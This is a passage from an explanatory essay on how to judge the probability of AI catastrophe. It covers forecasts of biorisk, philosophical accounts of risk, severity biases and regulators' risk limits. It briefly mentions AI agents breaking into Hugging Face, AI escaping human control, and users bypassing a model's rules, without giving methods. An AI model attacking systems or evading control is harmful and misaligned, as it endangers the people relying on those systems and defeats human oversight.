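Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes what they consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities, so it does not show that catastrophe is very unlikely. Someone who agrees with them about the median could still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, just as a homeowner who expects a year without a fire still buys insurance. The essay also excludes military AI, where governments may be less cautious than hospitals and outsiders can see much less.

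Catastrophic misalignment has been called a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed this kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. The chance of settling the question is a good reason to pay for research, but it doesn't lower the present probability, just as 2% remained the best estimate for YR4 until astronomers had new measurements.

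### Whether the defences will come in time

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators might act too late if people adopted AI very quickly for important tasks. They had seen no examples of this when they wrote their essay, and they named the speed of adoption as a key measure to watch.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. The project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to become capable enough to disprove any argument about what it can't do. If that happens, the years hospitals take to approve new software will hardly matter, because the important adoption will have taken place inside the AI companies. Kokotajlo's Senate testimony about how much of those companies' code AI writes suggests that adoption there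 has been fast.

Another objection holds even if AI never improves itself. Slow adoption restrains people who follow rules, but a criminal doesn't need a hospital's approval to attack it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took access without first earning it by performing well on less important tasks. Caution among users is therefore a better defence against accidents than against attacks, and the argument that catastrophic attacks are unlikely has to rely on email filters, screening and the other outside defences.

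In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to a writer who agreed that AI's economic effects had so far been normal but was far more pessimistic about cyber and biological risks, and who wanted restrictions on what companies could release. They argue that governments can improve resilience without such restrictions, but admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. That reluctance matters to a forecaster because unfunded defences don't stop attacks. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference are more optimistic about society's readiness for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

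The essay also contains testable predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have disproved these predictions or soon will. If so, that would weaken their broader claim that AI won't be much more capable than people assisted by AI. But the prediction about persuasion only covers getting people to act against their own interests, so an experiment in which people change their opinions without any harm to themselves doesn't test it.

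The hospital example shows how much depends on timing. Suppose the defences have a 5% chance of failing if criminals get the weapon after 2032, and an 80% chance if they get it sooner. A reader who thinks there is a one in four chance of the early date would calculate:

chance that defences fail = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.2375

chance of catastrophe = 0.24 × 0.2375 = 0.057, or 5.7%

The reader's 5.7% is nearly five times the analyst's 1.2%, although the two agree about what will probably happen. More than four fifths of the 5.7% comes from the early date, which the reader considers unlikely.

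### Epidemics with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people.

The median expert put this at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. In the institute's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the assumption is that AI reaches this level in the first quarter of 2026. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

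A person who accepts the 1.5% thinks AI has made the danger five times as great, but still expects no such epidemic in 2028, at odds of about 66 to 1. The difference is more noticeable over a decade. If the yearly chances stayed the same, the probability of at least one epidemic in that time would be 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

Most of the forecasters expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. Within months, the institute and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. The institute thought AI had probably met another of its conditions by performing well on long questions about creating biological threats.

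A forecaster who had given 0.3% and 1.5% should then have moved to about 1.5%, unless the result changed her mind about the test. She might have decided that the test was easier than it had seemed, or that knowing how to correct an experiment is very different from being able to carry one out. The research group Active Site examined that difference in a randomised trial of how much access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that if a later trial found a fivefold improvement, the chance of an outbreak would be twice as high. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much newer models could help a beginner.

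The experts thought that safeguards could remove most of the added danger. They gave a 1.25% chance of the epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but only 0.4% if two sets of safeguards were also in force. The first would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models private and prevent users from bypassing the models' rules. The second would require major economies to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar material check their customers and orders. A reader who sees an even chance that both sets will be in force, and otherwise expects no safeguards, would average the two figures and get about 0.8%.

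### Three accounts of what makes a risk high

A reader of that study might call the risk of an epidemic high and the epidemic unlikely. If risk means expected loss, the two judgments are consistent, because a 1.5% chance of 100,000 deaths is an expected loss of 1,500. Philosophers have also proposed three accounts of risk that leave severity out, only some of which allow an improbable event to be a high risk.

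On the traditional account, the risk of an event is its probability given the evidence, so "high risk, low probability" is a contradiction.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard rejects this account using an example of two imaginary bombs, which Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) discuss in *Varieties of Risk*. Both bombs are in a populated area, nobody can find them in time, and each has a 1 in 14 million chance of exploding. The first explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw. The second explodes only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs (about two kilometres), the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a complete sentence in Polish during her next speech.

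Pritchard judges the lottery bomb clearly riskier, although both bombs are equally likely to go off. On his modal account, risk depends on how easily an event could happen, meaning how little the world would have to differ for it to occur. The lottery bomb would go off if just a few balls fell differently, while the second would go off only if the world were very different. In the 1961 bomber crash in North Carolina, the modal risk of a nuclear explosion was high, whatever its probability, because only one switch prevented it.

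Ebert and colleagues propose a third account, which they call normic. An event is a high risk if it would be normal, meaning it would need no special explanation. A car's failure to start needs an explanation, such as a flat battery, but six particular lottery numbers coming up does not, because some set of numbers had to. This account also makes the lottery bomb the riskier one, since the horse's victory, the football score and the sentence of Polish would each need explaining.

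Ebert and colleagues tested Pritchard's judgement on 105 people in Britain. When asked which bomb they would rather live near, 55 chose the one with the horse, 17 chose the lottery bomb and 33 had no preference. But most of the 105 said the two bombs were equally risky, and only about a third thought the lottery bomb was riskier. Even among the 55, more than a third called the risks equal. The survey is better evidence for Pritchard's claim about what people prefer than for his claim about what they mean by "risk".

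The preference may have a simpler cause. People can work out the odds of a lottery, but they have to trust the 1 in 14 million chance given for the other bomb, and they may not believe it. A bookmaker offered Ebert and colleagues odds of 5,000 to 1 on a result like the football score. If all three events were that unlikely and were independent, the chance of an explosion would be 1 in 125 billion.

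Ebert and colleagues' main objection to the modal account concerns a person about to drill into a wall that may contain asbestos. The actual world is the closest possible world to itself, so if the wall contains asbestos, the modal risk is as high as it can be, however good the evidence was that the wall was safe. She can't judge that the risk is low without judging that there is no asbestos, which is what she wanted help deciding.

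*Are all truths maximally risky?* (Grossi, 2025) defends this consequence. Grossi argues that a person who gets shot was not safe from being shot, whatever the evidence suggested beforehand. Pritchard distinguishes the actual risk from what it would be reasonable to believe about it. Both replies make sense for someone investigating an accident afterwards, but they don't help a forecaster, who has only the evidence available before the event.

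The modal and normic accounts share another problem, which Ebert and colleagues illustrate with a third bomb. It explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up, a chance of about 1 in a billion. The balls could fall that way as easily as they could for the first bomb, and the result would need no more explanation. Both accounts therefore rate the two bombs as equally risky, even though the third is about 80 times less likely to explode. Grossi describes a starker case from Pritchard, in which everyone must enter a lottery and the winner is tortured. On the modal account, each person is at high risk of winning, even as the number of tickets grows and the probability approaches zero.

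*A unified theory of risk* (Hirvelä and Paterson, 2024) also argues that these accounts fail to add up small risks. Someone who loses a bet if a die lands on 5 or 6 should count as being at greater risk than someone who loses only on a 6. But a 5 and a 6 are equally close and equally normal possibilities, so both accounts treat the bets as equally risky. This would be a serious mistake in a forecast of catastrophe, because many unlikely routes can together make a disaster likely.

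To avoid these problems, Hirvelä and Paterson combine probability with closeness. They count all the possible worlds in which the event happens but give more weight to the ones most like our own. In one of their examples, five worlds have weights of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. An event that happens only in the first world gets a risk of 1/3, rather than the 1/5 it would get if all five worlds counted equally. The weights make a near miss count for more without making every possible accident a high risk. However, nobody knows how to measure how closely a world in which AI escapes human control resembles our own.

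| Account | What makes a risk high | Can a very improbable event be a high risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Probability multiplied by severity | Yes, if the harm is large enough |
| Probabilistic | Probability, given the evidence | No |
| Modal | How little would have to change | Yes |
| Normic | How little explanation the event would need | Yes |
| Hirvelä and Paterson | Share of possible worlds, with more weight on close ones | Only if closeness makes up for the low probability |

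Ebert and colleagues think the probabilistic and normic meanings of "risk" are both legitimate. Grossi would keep the probabilistic and modal ones. Hirvelä and Paterson object that accepting more than one meaning leaves people without a rule for choosing between them or a way to calculate with a mixture of them. Someone who calls AI a high risk and a catastrophe improbable may mean that very little is preventing one. That is useful to know, but readers still need the probability, because the description can fit both a very small probability and a much larger one.

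### Believing that something will happen

People who say they don't expect a catastrophe may mean that they give it a low probability, or that they believe it won't happen. Philosophers use lotteries to show that these are different. Someone who buys one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner has a 99.9999% chance of losing. If those odds justified believing that his ticket will lose, they would justify the same belief about every other ticket. He would then believe that all the tickets will lose, although he knows that one will win. Many philosophers conclude that he should think his ticket almost certain to lose without believing outright that it will.

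On the normic account, a person who believes he will lose a lottery because of the odds alone runs a high normic risk of being wrong, since a win would need no special explanation. Once a newspaper prints winning numbers that differ from his, he can believe he lost, even if newspapers misprint numbers more often than one time in a million, because a misprint would need explaining.

The kind of evidence matters in court too. Hirvelä and Paterson discuss two cases in which a bus injures a pedestrian. In one, nobody sees whose bus it was, but the Blue Bus Company owns 75% of the buses on that street. In the other, the victim says it was a Blue Bus, and such witnesses are right 75% of the time. Many people would hold the company liable only in the second case, although the probability is the same in both.

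Much of the evidence about AI catastrophe is statistical, such as base rates and survey medians. It can justify a probability of 5% without giving anyone the sense that a particular disaster is coming. A forecaster can therefore say "5%" and honestly add that she doesn't believe the catastrophe will happen. But she shouldn't say she believes it won't happen, because 5% is far too high for that.

In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that the main obstacle to preventing disasters is that people may have every reason to know a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it will really happen. His example comes from the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. Dupuy concludes that more information won't be enough. He wants people to think of the catastrophe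 as already part of the future, unless some accident prevents it, so that it becomes real enough for them to act.

Dupuy's description fits a company director who insures a warehouse against a 1% chance of fire but ignores a 10% chance of a cyber attack that would cost the company just as much and that she could prevent just as cheaply. She can state the probability of the attack, but she doesn't act as if she believed it. The description fits the analyst in the hospital example less well, because she has a reason for her 1.2% and would spend money to keep the defences working. A critic who says she secretly knows the catastrophe is coming has given no evidence about the hospitals. Dupuy's claim is also stronger for dangers that scientists understand well, such as climate change, than for AI, where nobody knows that a catastrophe is coming.

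Dupuy's remedy is a way to motivate people, but it would make a poor forecasting method, because anyone who treats the catastrophe as already part of the future has stopped asking how probable it is.

### Where the doubt becomes inconsistent

The analyst's 1.2% assumes that hospitals have the defences that the hospital security budget would pay for. Without any defences, her figure is 24%. A senator who opposes the budget can still use 1.2% as a forecast if he expects the budget to pass, but he would be wrong to vote against it on the grounds that 1.2% shows the money is unnecessary.

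The epidemic study's 0.4% estimate assumes both sets of safeguards, including one that would stop companies from publishing their most advanced models. People who want those models to be freely available therefore can't apply the estimate to the policy they favour. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support open release, though they admit it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would rely on screening and other outside defences, but the estimate doesn't show how well screening would work alone.

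A warning can also persuade people to prevent what it predicts, so the absence of a disaster does not prove that the warning was unnecessary. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose work influenced Dupuy, wrote that it would be the height of injustice to mock alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might confuse 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people decided the warnings had been pointless, although programmers had found and fixed real faults.

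Sceptics can make a better argument from Italy and some other countries, which started late, spent much less and also had few serious failures. This suggests that part of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary, though the late starters also benefited from software that foreign companies had already repaired. Comparing places that acted with places that didn't gives much better evidence about whether people needed a warning than the quiet New Year alone.

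Some doubters concede that a danger is real "in principle" but mean only that nobody can prove it impossible. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, either. Something is dangerous if it could readily cause great harm under certain conditions, so a person who accepts that a danger is real should be able to describe those conditions. Someone whose estimate of the risk would stay the same whatever testers found has conceded almost nothing. The sceptics in the 2023 debate described such conditions when they named abilities that would raise their estimate tenfold if testers found them in AI.

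## How the size of a harm distorts judgements of its likelihood

When the analyst gave hospital defences a 5% chance of failing, she was supposed to ignore how many patients would die if they did. Expected loss is probability multiplied by severity, so if severity also raises her probability estimate, she counts the deaths twice. Psychologists call this influence of severity on probability estimates the severity effect, and they have tried to measure it.

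### Poisoned apples and sour ones

The effect of a harm's severity on its judged likelihood is hard to isolate because worse harms are usually rarer, and people misjudge how often rare events happen even when the events are not severe. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimated that of common ones. A doctor who overestimates the chance of a malignant tumour may therefore be reacting to its rarity rather than its severity.

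Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided this problem with an invented orchard. People saw a grid of more than 2,000 coloured circles, each representing an apple tree. One group read that the yellow trees bore deadly fruit and that the farmer's young daughter often picked apples there. The other group read that the yellow trees' apples were merely sour. Both groups estimated the chance that a randomly picked apple would come from a yellow tree. The two groups saw the same three grids, in which fewer than 5%, about half and more than 90% of the trees were yellow, so the right answers were the same for both.

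The group with the poisoned apples gave higher estimates, both in the original experiment and in two repeats. The statistics in Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), imply an average gap of roughly five percentage points in the first experiment and three in the others. Three points make little difference to an estimate of 50%, but they would turn 1% into 4%. The experiments cannot show whether that happens, because participants answered on a scale with five-point steps and could not choose 1%.

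The effect disappeared in another story. A bomber running out of fuel had to drop its bomb on a landscape with a river through it, and the bomb would explode unless it fell in the water. The land was a crowded city in one version and empty fields in the other, but people gave almost the same estimates for both. Harris suspected that the effect depended on whether anyone could still act, since the farmer could keep his daughter out of the orchard but the pilot had no choice left.

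Harris and his colleagues therefore wrote two new versions of the poisoned orchard scenario. In one, the farmer wanted the estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence. In the other, he had run out of ways to protect his daughter. Participants gave higher estimates when he could still do something. A final experiment, about debris from military aircraft, varied both severity and control. Harris reports that severity raised the estimates only when the air force had yet to choose its training site. However, the standard test found no significant difference in this effect between the two situations, so the evidence that control is necessary is weaker than the evidence that severity matters.

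Fear does not explain these results well. People tend to be most afraid when they have no control, so fear should have raised the estimates most for the farmer who could do nothing.

### Leaning towards the cheaper mistake

Harris prefers an explanation that the psychologist Elke Weber set out in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (1994). Someone who has to give a single figure for an uncertain quantity knows that it may be wrong. If one kind of mistake would be worse than the other, which is known as asymmetric loss, the person shifts the figure to make the worse mistake less likely.

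Weber illustrates this with a used Volvo. A mechanic values the car at $2,300, and an uncle who repairs his own cars values it at $1,800. Giving the mechanic's opinion 70% of the weight produces an estimate of $2,150. A buyer fears paying too much, so she might lower this by a quarter of the $500 gap between the two opinions, to $2,025. A seller fears selling for too little and might raise it by the same amount, to $2,275. In an experiment, people told to advise buyers gave more weight to low valuations, and people told to advise sellers gave more weight to high ones, although both groups were supposed to judge the car's true value.

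The same reasoning works for probabilities. Suppose an analyst thinks the true chance of an attack could be anything from 0% to 10%, with every value equally plausible. Her best estimate is 5%. But suppose each point by which she underestimates the chance costs four times as much as each point by which she overestimates it, because an unprepared hospital loses patients while an overprepared one only wastes money. If she reports r%, her expected cost is:

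4 × (10 − r)²/20 + r²/20

This is 6.25 when r is 5 and falls to its minimum of 4 when r is 8. She should therefore say 8% if the hospital will prepare for whatever number she gives.

A forecaster who thinks an attack has a 5% chance of happening should not say 8% out of caution if someone is going to multiply the number by the deaths. For an attack that would kill 10,000 people, this raises the expected loss from 500 deaths to 800, and her readers may then add a safety margin of their own. Harris calls this kind of shading a rational response to uncertainty, which is fair for a farmer deciding about a fence. In a published forecast, it does harm unless the forecaster says how much she has added, because readers cannot otherwise subtract it.

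Asymmetric loss can also push estimates down. An official who would lose his job for evacuating a city unnecessarily has a reason to lower his estimate, and so does an executive whose customers might leave if she called her product dangerous. If the theory is right, campaigners for AI safety should give higher figures in public than in an anonymous survey, and some company leaders should give lower ones. Comparing a person's public and private answers would be a good test.

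### What "unlikely" means when the outcome is worse

Many forecasts express likelihood in words, which allow a larger severity effect than coloured circles do. Harris and Corner asked people what probability they would give to a rise in sea level described as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". People gave a higher probability when the rise would make an island disappear than when high cliffs protected the island. The rise was the same in both cases, so how often such rises happen can't explain the difference.

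Outside the laboratory, harms usually differ in frequency as well as severity, and the difference in frequency can hide the effect of severity. Weber describes an earlier experiment in which most people took a "slight chance" of a stomach upset to mean a higher probability than a "slight chance" of skin cancer, because stomach upsets are common. People who thought they were equally likely to get either gave skin cancer the higher probability. So when Clapper called a catastrophic cyber attack "remote", a listener who thought about the destruction might have inferred a higher probability than one who thought about how rarely such attacks happen.

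Severity also affects how professionals judge likelihood. Researchers told weather forecasters in Southeast Asia the numerical chance that heavy rain would have a certain impact, and asked them to place a warning on a chart with separate scales for likelihood and severity. Although they could show severity on its own scale, the forecasters overall put severe impacts in a higher likelihood category than minor ones with the same numerical chance.

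The result varied between countries and between studies. In the first study, with 150 forecasters, the effect appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In the second, with 213, it appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in the Philippines or Malaysia. The link was more consistent when the researchers used each forecaster's own judgement of severity. In all four countries, forecasters who considered an impact worse also tended to rate it as more likely.

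The researchers also asked the forecasters to turn warnings back into numbers, and the forecasters gave higher numbers for severe impacts than for minor ones in the same likelihood category. Severity can therefore raise the perceived probability of a harm twice, first when an expert chooses a word and again when someone reads it. Publishing a number such as "3%" at least prevents the second increase, if the reader remembers the number.

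### When the odds stop mattering

Strong feelings can make people ignore a probability they know. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser call this probability neglect in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010). They describe an experiment that asked people how much they would pay to avoid a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. When the threat was losing $20, the amount was 18 times as high at the higher chance.

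Paying $10 to avoid an almost certain shock is reasonable. Paying $7 to avoid a 1% chance of one is strange, because someone paying at that rate would give about $700 to avoid a certain shock. The experiment therefore suggests that people overreact to small chances of frightening things rather than underreact to large ones.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser also asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. The table gives the average answers at Harvard.

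| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

A tenfold difference in the risk had a large effect on the students who read the plain description but little effect on the others. Some of the groups had fewer than 20 people, and Sunstein and Zeckhauser warn against firm conclusions. A separate study of radiation found a similar pattern with anger. People reacted much more strongly to nuclear waste than to radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements, even when the risks were identical.

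These experiments measured payments and reactions. They show that a frightened person may act the same way whatever the probability is, but not that she gets the probability wrong. Senator Kennedy's concern about even a 1% chance of superior AI is not a sign of probability neglect, because a 1% chance of so large a harm has a large expected loss. He would be neglecting probability if he wanted exactly the same response to a one-in-a-billion chance.

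Vivid causes can also distort how much people say they would pay for protection. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite a finding that people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, even though the broader policy also covers terrorism. As a group, the AI researchers whose median estimate was higher when the question named loss of control made a similar mistake.

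### Dread, unfamiliarity and harms nobody remembers

In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on many qualities, such as how new they were, how well science understood them and how many people they could kill at once. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between hazards. These were dread, the sense that a hazard is catastrophic, deadly and out of control, and how unknown the hazard seemed. Hazards that score high on both, such as nuclear power, can seem much riskier to the public than their record of deaths suggests.

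AI looks like a hazard of this kind. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes it as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, unlike traffic, which is familiar. The study assumes this rather than demonstrating it, but the description fits recent warnings, which are mostly about losing control of something new.

Control seems to have opposite effects here. Slovic's respondents found a hazard more alarming when they could not control it, while Harris's participants raised their estimates of a harm's likelihood when someone could control it. The findings are compatible because Slovic's respondents rated how risky something felt, while Harris's participants estimated a probability that might guide a decision. A person who thinks nobody can stop AI could feel great dread but have no reason to inflate a forecast.

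Unfamiliarity can also make people underestimate a danger. Yudkowsky (2008) discusses the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People asked whether more English words have R as their first or third letter tend to think of words like "rope" before words like "park", and wrongly choose the first letter. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so someone who relies on memory will find one hard to take seriously. But films have given most people a vivid picture of machines attacking humans, which may affect their judgement as a memory would. We therefore can't tell from availability alone whether the public's estimate is too low or too high. There is more reason to expect people to underestimate undramatic routes to catastrophe, such as a slow loss of control over institutions, because these are harder to picture.

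Some evidence from public opinion suggests that people attend more to harms they know. According to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain found more concern about AI's immediate harms, such as discrimination and lost jobs, than about threats to humanity. Dramatic warnings about the future did not remove this concern. But the participants may have considered the immediate harms more probable, in which case their concern was sensible and need not reflect bias.

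### The dispute over unrealistic optimism

Another supposed reason people dismiss catastrophe is that they think bad things happen to others. Since 1980, psychologists have usually tested this by asking people to compare their own chance of a misfortune with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The average answer for bad events is usually below zero. Because a whole population can't be safer than its own average, researchers took this as proof of optimism.

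Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, argue that the scale can produce this result without any optimism. Imagine people who know their own future perfectly, in a country where 6% will get lung cancer. Those 6% answer +3, the highest number available. The other 94% know they are a little safer than average and answer −1. The average is:

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

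The group looks optimistic even though everyone has told the truth. The answers would balance only if the unlucky 6% chose a number above 15, which the scale doesn't allow. Small samples exaggerate the apparent optimism because they often contain too few of the unlucky minority.

Rare good events can separate the two explanations. Optimists should rate themselves more likely than average to experience one, whereas on a limited scale most people will correctly rate themselves less likely. Harris and colleagues asked 102 female students in Cardiff how likely they were, compared with average, to experience each of 40 events. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students averaged −0.32 for the bad events, which looked like optimism, and −0.46 for the good ones, which looked like pessimism. The perceived frequency of an event explained 58% of the variation between events, while its desirability explained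 none by itself.

The researchers found no optimism in any of their five studies once they had allowed for such problems, and in two they found a severity effect instead. Their work undermines much of the best-known evidence for unrealistic optimism, but it doesn't prove that nobody is optimistic. Results from a study of young women's careers and illnesses also may not apply to forecasters of global disasters.

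A simpler reason to keep this dispute out of arguments about extinction is that the traditional test compares one person's risk with everybody else's, and extinction would kill everybody. Even if people believe they are luckier than their neighbours, that belief can't explain why they would expect humanity to survive.

### Measuring danger and likelihood separately for AI

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 things AI might do or cause, from creating many jobs to considering humans a threat. Each person rated 15 of them, chosen at random, with separate ratings for how likely each one was and how risky it would be.

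Across the 71 scenarios, the correlation between likelihood and risk was 0.144 for the experts and 0.212 for the public. Neither is statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a correlation of about 0.23 for 71 scenarios. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which also used 71 statements, reports a correlation of 0.150 for the public. Even at 0.212, differences in perceived risk would account for only about 4% of the differences in expected likelihood.

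People can therefore call an AI scenario dangerous without expecting it to happen. They can also expect a scenario they call dangerous, as most did with the misuse of AI by criminals, which they considered the riskiest scenario and the second most likely. The experts generally rated the scenarios as more likely and less risky than the public did. In the Delphi study, the experts' main concerns similarly didn't match their severity ratings.

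These weak correlations don't disprove the severity effect. The scenarios differ in much more than severity, and if the worst ones really are less likely, that could cancel out any tendency for severity to raise people's estimates, just as the frequency of stomach upsets hid the effect for skin cancer. To find the effect, researchers would have to describe the same AI failure to two groups and change only its consequences, as in the orchard. The correlations do rule out the idea that people's forecasts about AI are just a measure of how frightened they are.

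### Checks a forecaster can use

The best-supported check follows the orchard example by comparing the feared event with a harmless one that has the same causes. An analyst who gives a 5% chance that an AI agent will break into a hospital's network could ask herself how likely it is to break into a garden centre's network with the same software and defences. If she says 2%, she needs a reason for the difference, such as an attacker's greater interest in hospitals. Without one, she probably added the extra three percentage points because a hospital break-in could harm patients.

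The Southeast Asian researchers found some evidence that such comparisons help. When they asked forecasters to choose between two ways of issuing a warning, only 17% to 32% in each country chose the one that raised the likelihood because the harm was severe. Many more had done so when they judged one warning at a time. The researchers did not test whether forecasters would give better estimates after making the comparison.

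Estimating the likelihood of a harm before discussing its severity is sensible, but the evidence for doing so is indirect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median probability of catastrophe among 89 people at a Harvard event rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience heard arguments as well as descriptions of extinction, so some of the newcomers may have had good reasons to change their minds. A forecaster who writes down a figure beforehand can at least see how far her estimate has moved and ask why. She can also give one step of the problem to someone who doesn't know what harm it could lead to. For instance, she could ask an engineer how often intruders get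 past a certain kind of login, without mentioning that it protects a power station.

Asking for "one in how many" lets people express very small probabilities, which a scale with steps of five points does not. Showing the public a list of rare events sharply lowered their estimates of the chance of extinction, so the way of asking matters, though this result doesn't establish which way is more accurate. The format is unlikely to remove the effect of severity. The orchard picture showed people individual trees, which is close to asking "one in how many", and they still gave higher estimates when the apples were poisoned.

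The last check is to state the chance that the event won't happen alongside the chance that it will. A forecaster who says "3% that it happens, 97% that it doesn't" has to consider whether she believes both numbers, and listeners are less likely to mistake her forecast for a prediction of disaster. None of the experiments described here tested this check. Stating both numbers might also make a serious danger sound negligible, so the forecaster should state its severity in a separate sentence.

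## Deciding what an unlikely catastrophe warrants

A forecaster who has kept severity out of her probability can safely multiply the two. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 3%. With about eight billion people alive, the expected losses are:

0.0038 × 8 billion = 30 million deaths

0.03 × 8 billion = 240 million deaths

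Both groups thought humanity would very probably survive. Even so, the lower figure exceeds most estimates of the death toll of the First World War.

Spread evenly over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, a 0.38% risk is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and a 3% risk is about 1 in 2,600. Because extinction kills everyone, these are also each person's yearly chances of dying this way. The risk from a reactor or a chemical plant is often expressed in the same form, so we can compare the forecasts with regulators' limits.

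### Limits for reactors and dams

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. HSE considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for members of the public who have to bear it for society's wider benefit. It considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. A risk between those levels is tolerable if the people responsible have made it as low as is reasonably practicable. HSE first suggested the 1 in 10,000 limit for nuclear power stations. HSE has a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people.

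The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) cover 360 dams and dikes in the western states. The case for action grows once a dam's yearly chance of failure exceeds 1 in 10,000, or its expected loss exceeds 0.001 deaths a year. A dam that could kill 100 people should therefore have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year. The limit never goes below one in a million, because the Bureau thinks further spending beyond that point achieves too little.

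| Limit | Yearly probability | Superforecasters (1 in 20,000) | AI experts (1 in 2,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, industrial accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Below | Above |
| HSE, highest tolerable risk to a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Below | Above |
| Bureau of Reclamation, dam that could kill up to 10 | 1 in 10,000 | Below | Above |
| Bureau of Reclamation, dam that could kill 1,000 or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | Above | Above |
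| HSE, broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | Above | Above |

Under HSE's limits, a 3% forecast would put AI in the unacceptable region, where a regulator would normally rule out an activity, whatever its benefits, unless someone could make it safer. AI could continue if the forecast were 0.38%. But its developers could not leave the risk as it is in either case, because both forecasts imply a risk far above one in a million a year. A forecast for 2100 would have to be under about 0.008% to fall below that level.

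These limits were not designed for extinction. HSE based its limit of 1 in 5,000 on the risk that British ministers considered just tolerable at the industrial sites on Canvey Island, on the Thames, and it warns that the limit may not suit even burst dams or crushes at sports stadiums. Its inspectors have extended the limit to larger accidents by assuming that twice as many deaths should be half as frequent. For eight billion deaths, that rule would allow one accident every 800 billion years, so it does not work at this scale.

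The comparison with dams is also weak because engineers can inspect a dam and estimate how likely each step towards failure is, whereas the AI forecasts are opinions. The Bureau of Reclamation considers even its own figures too inexact to justify a decision by themselves, and asks for a written argument that also covers the dam's design, condition and performance.

The Bureau defends its 1 in 10,000 figure by noting that an average American had about a 0.9% chance of dying in 2019, which is 90 times as high. By the same reasoning, the experts' forecast would raise that person's yearly risk by only about 4%. An individual could reasonably worry more about heart disease, but comparing individual risks leaves out the fact that heart disease leaves other people alive.

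### What a measure costs and what it achieves

A government that knows a risk is too high must still decide what to do about it. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* told inspectors of major chemical sites how to judge whether a safety measure was worth its cost. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. Operators had to adopt a sensible measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the guidance mentioned ten times the benefit as a possible upper limit where the risk was high.

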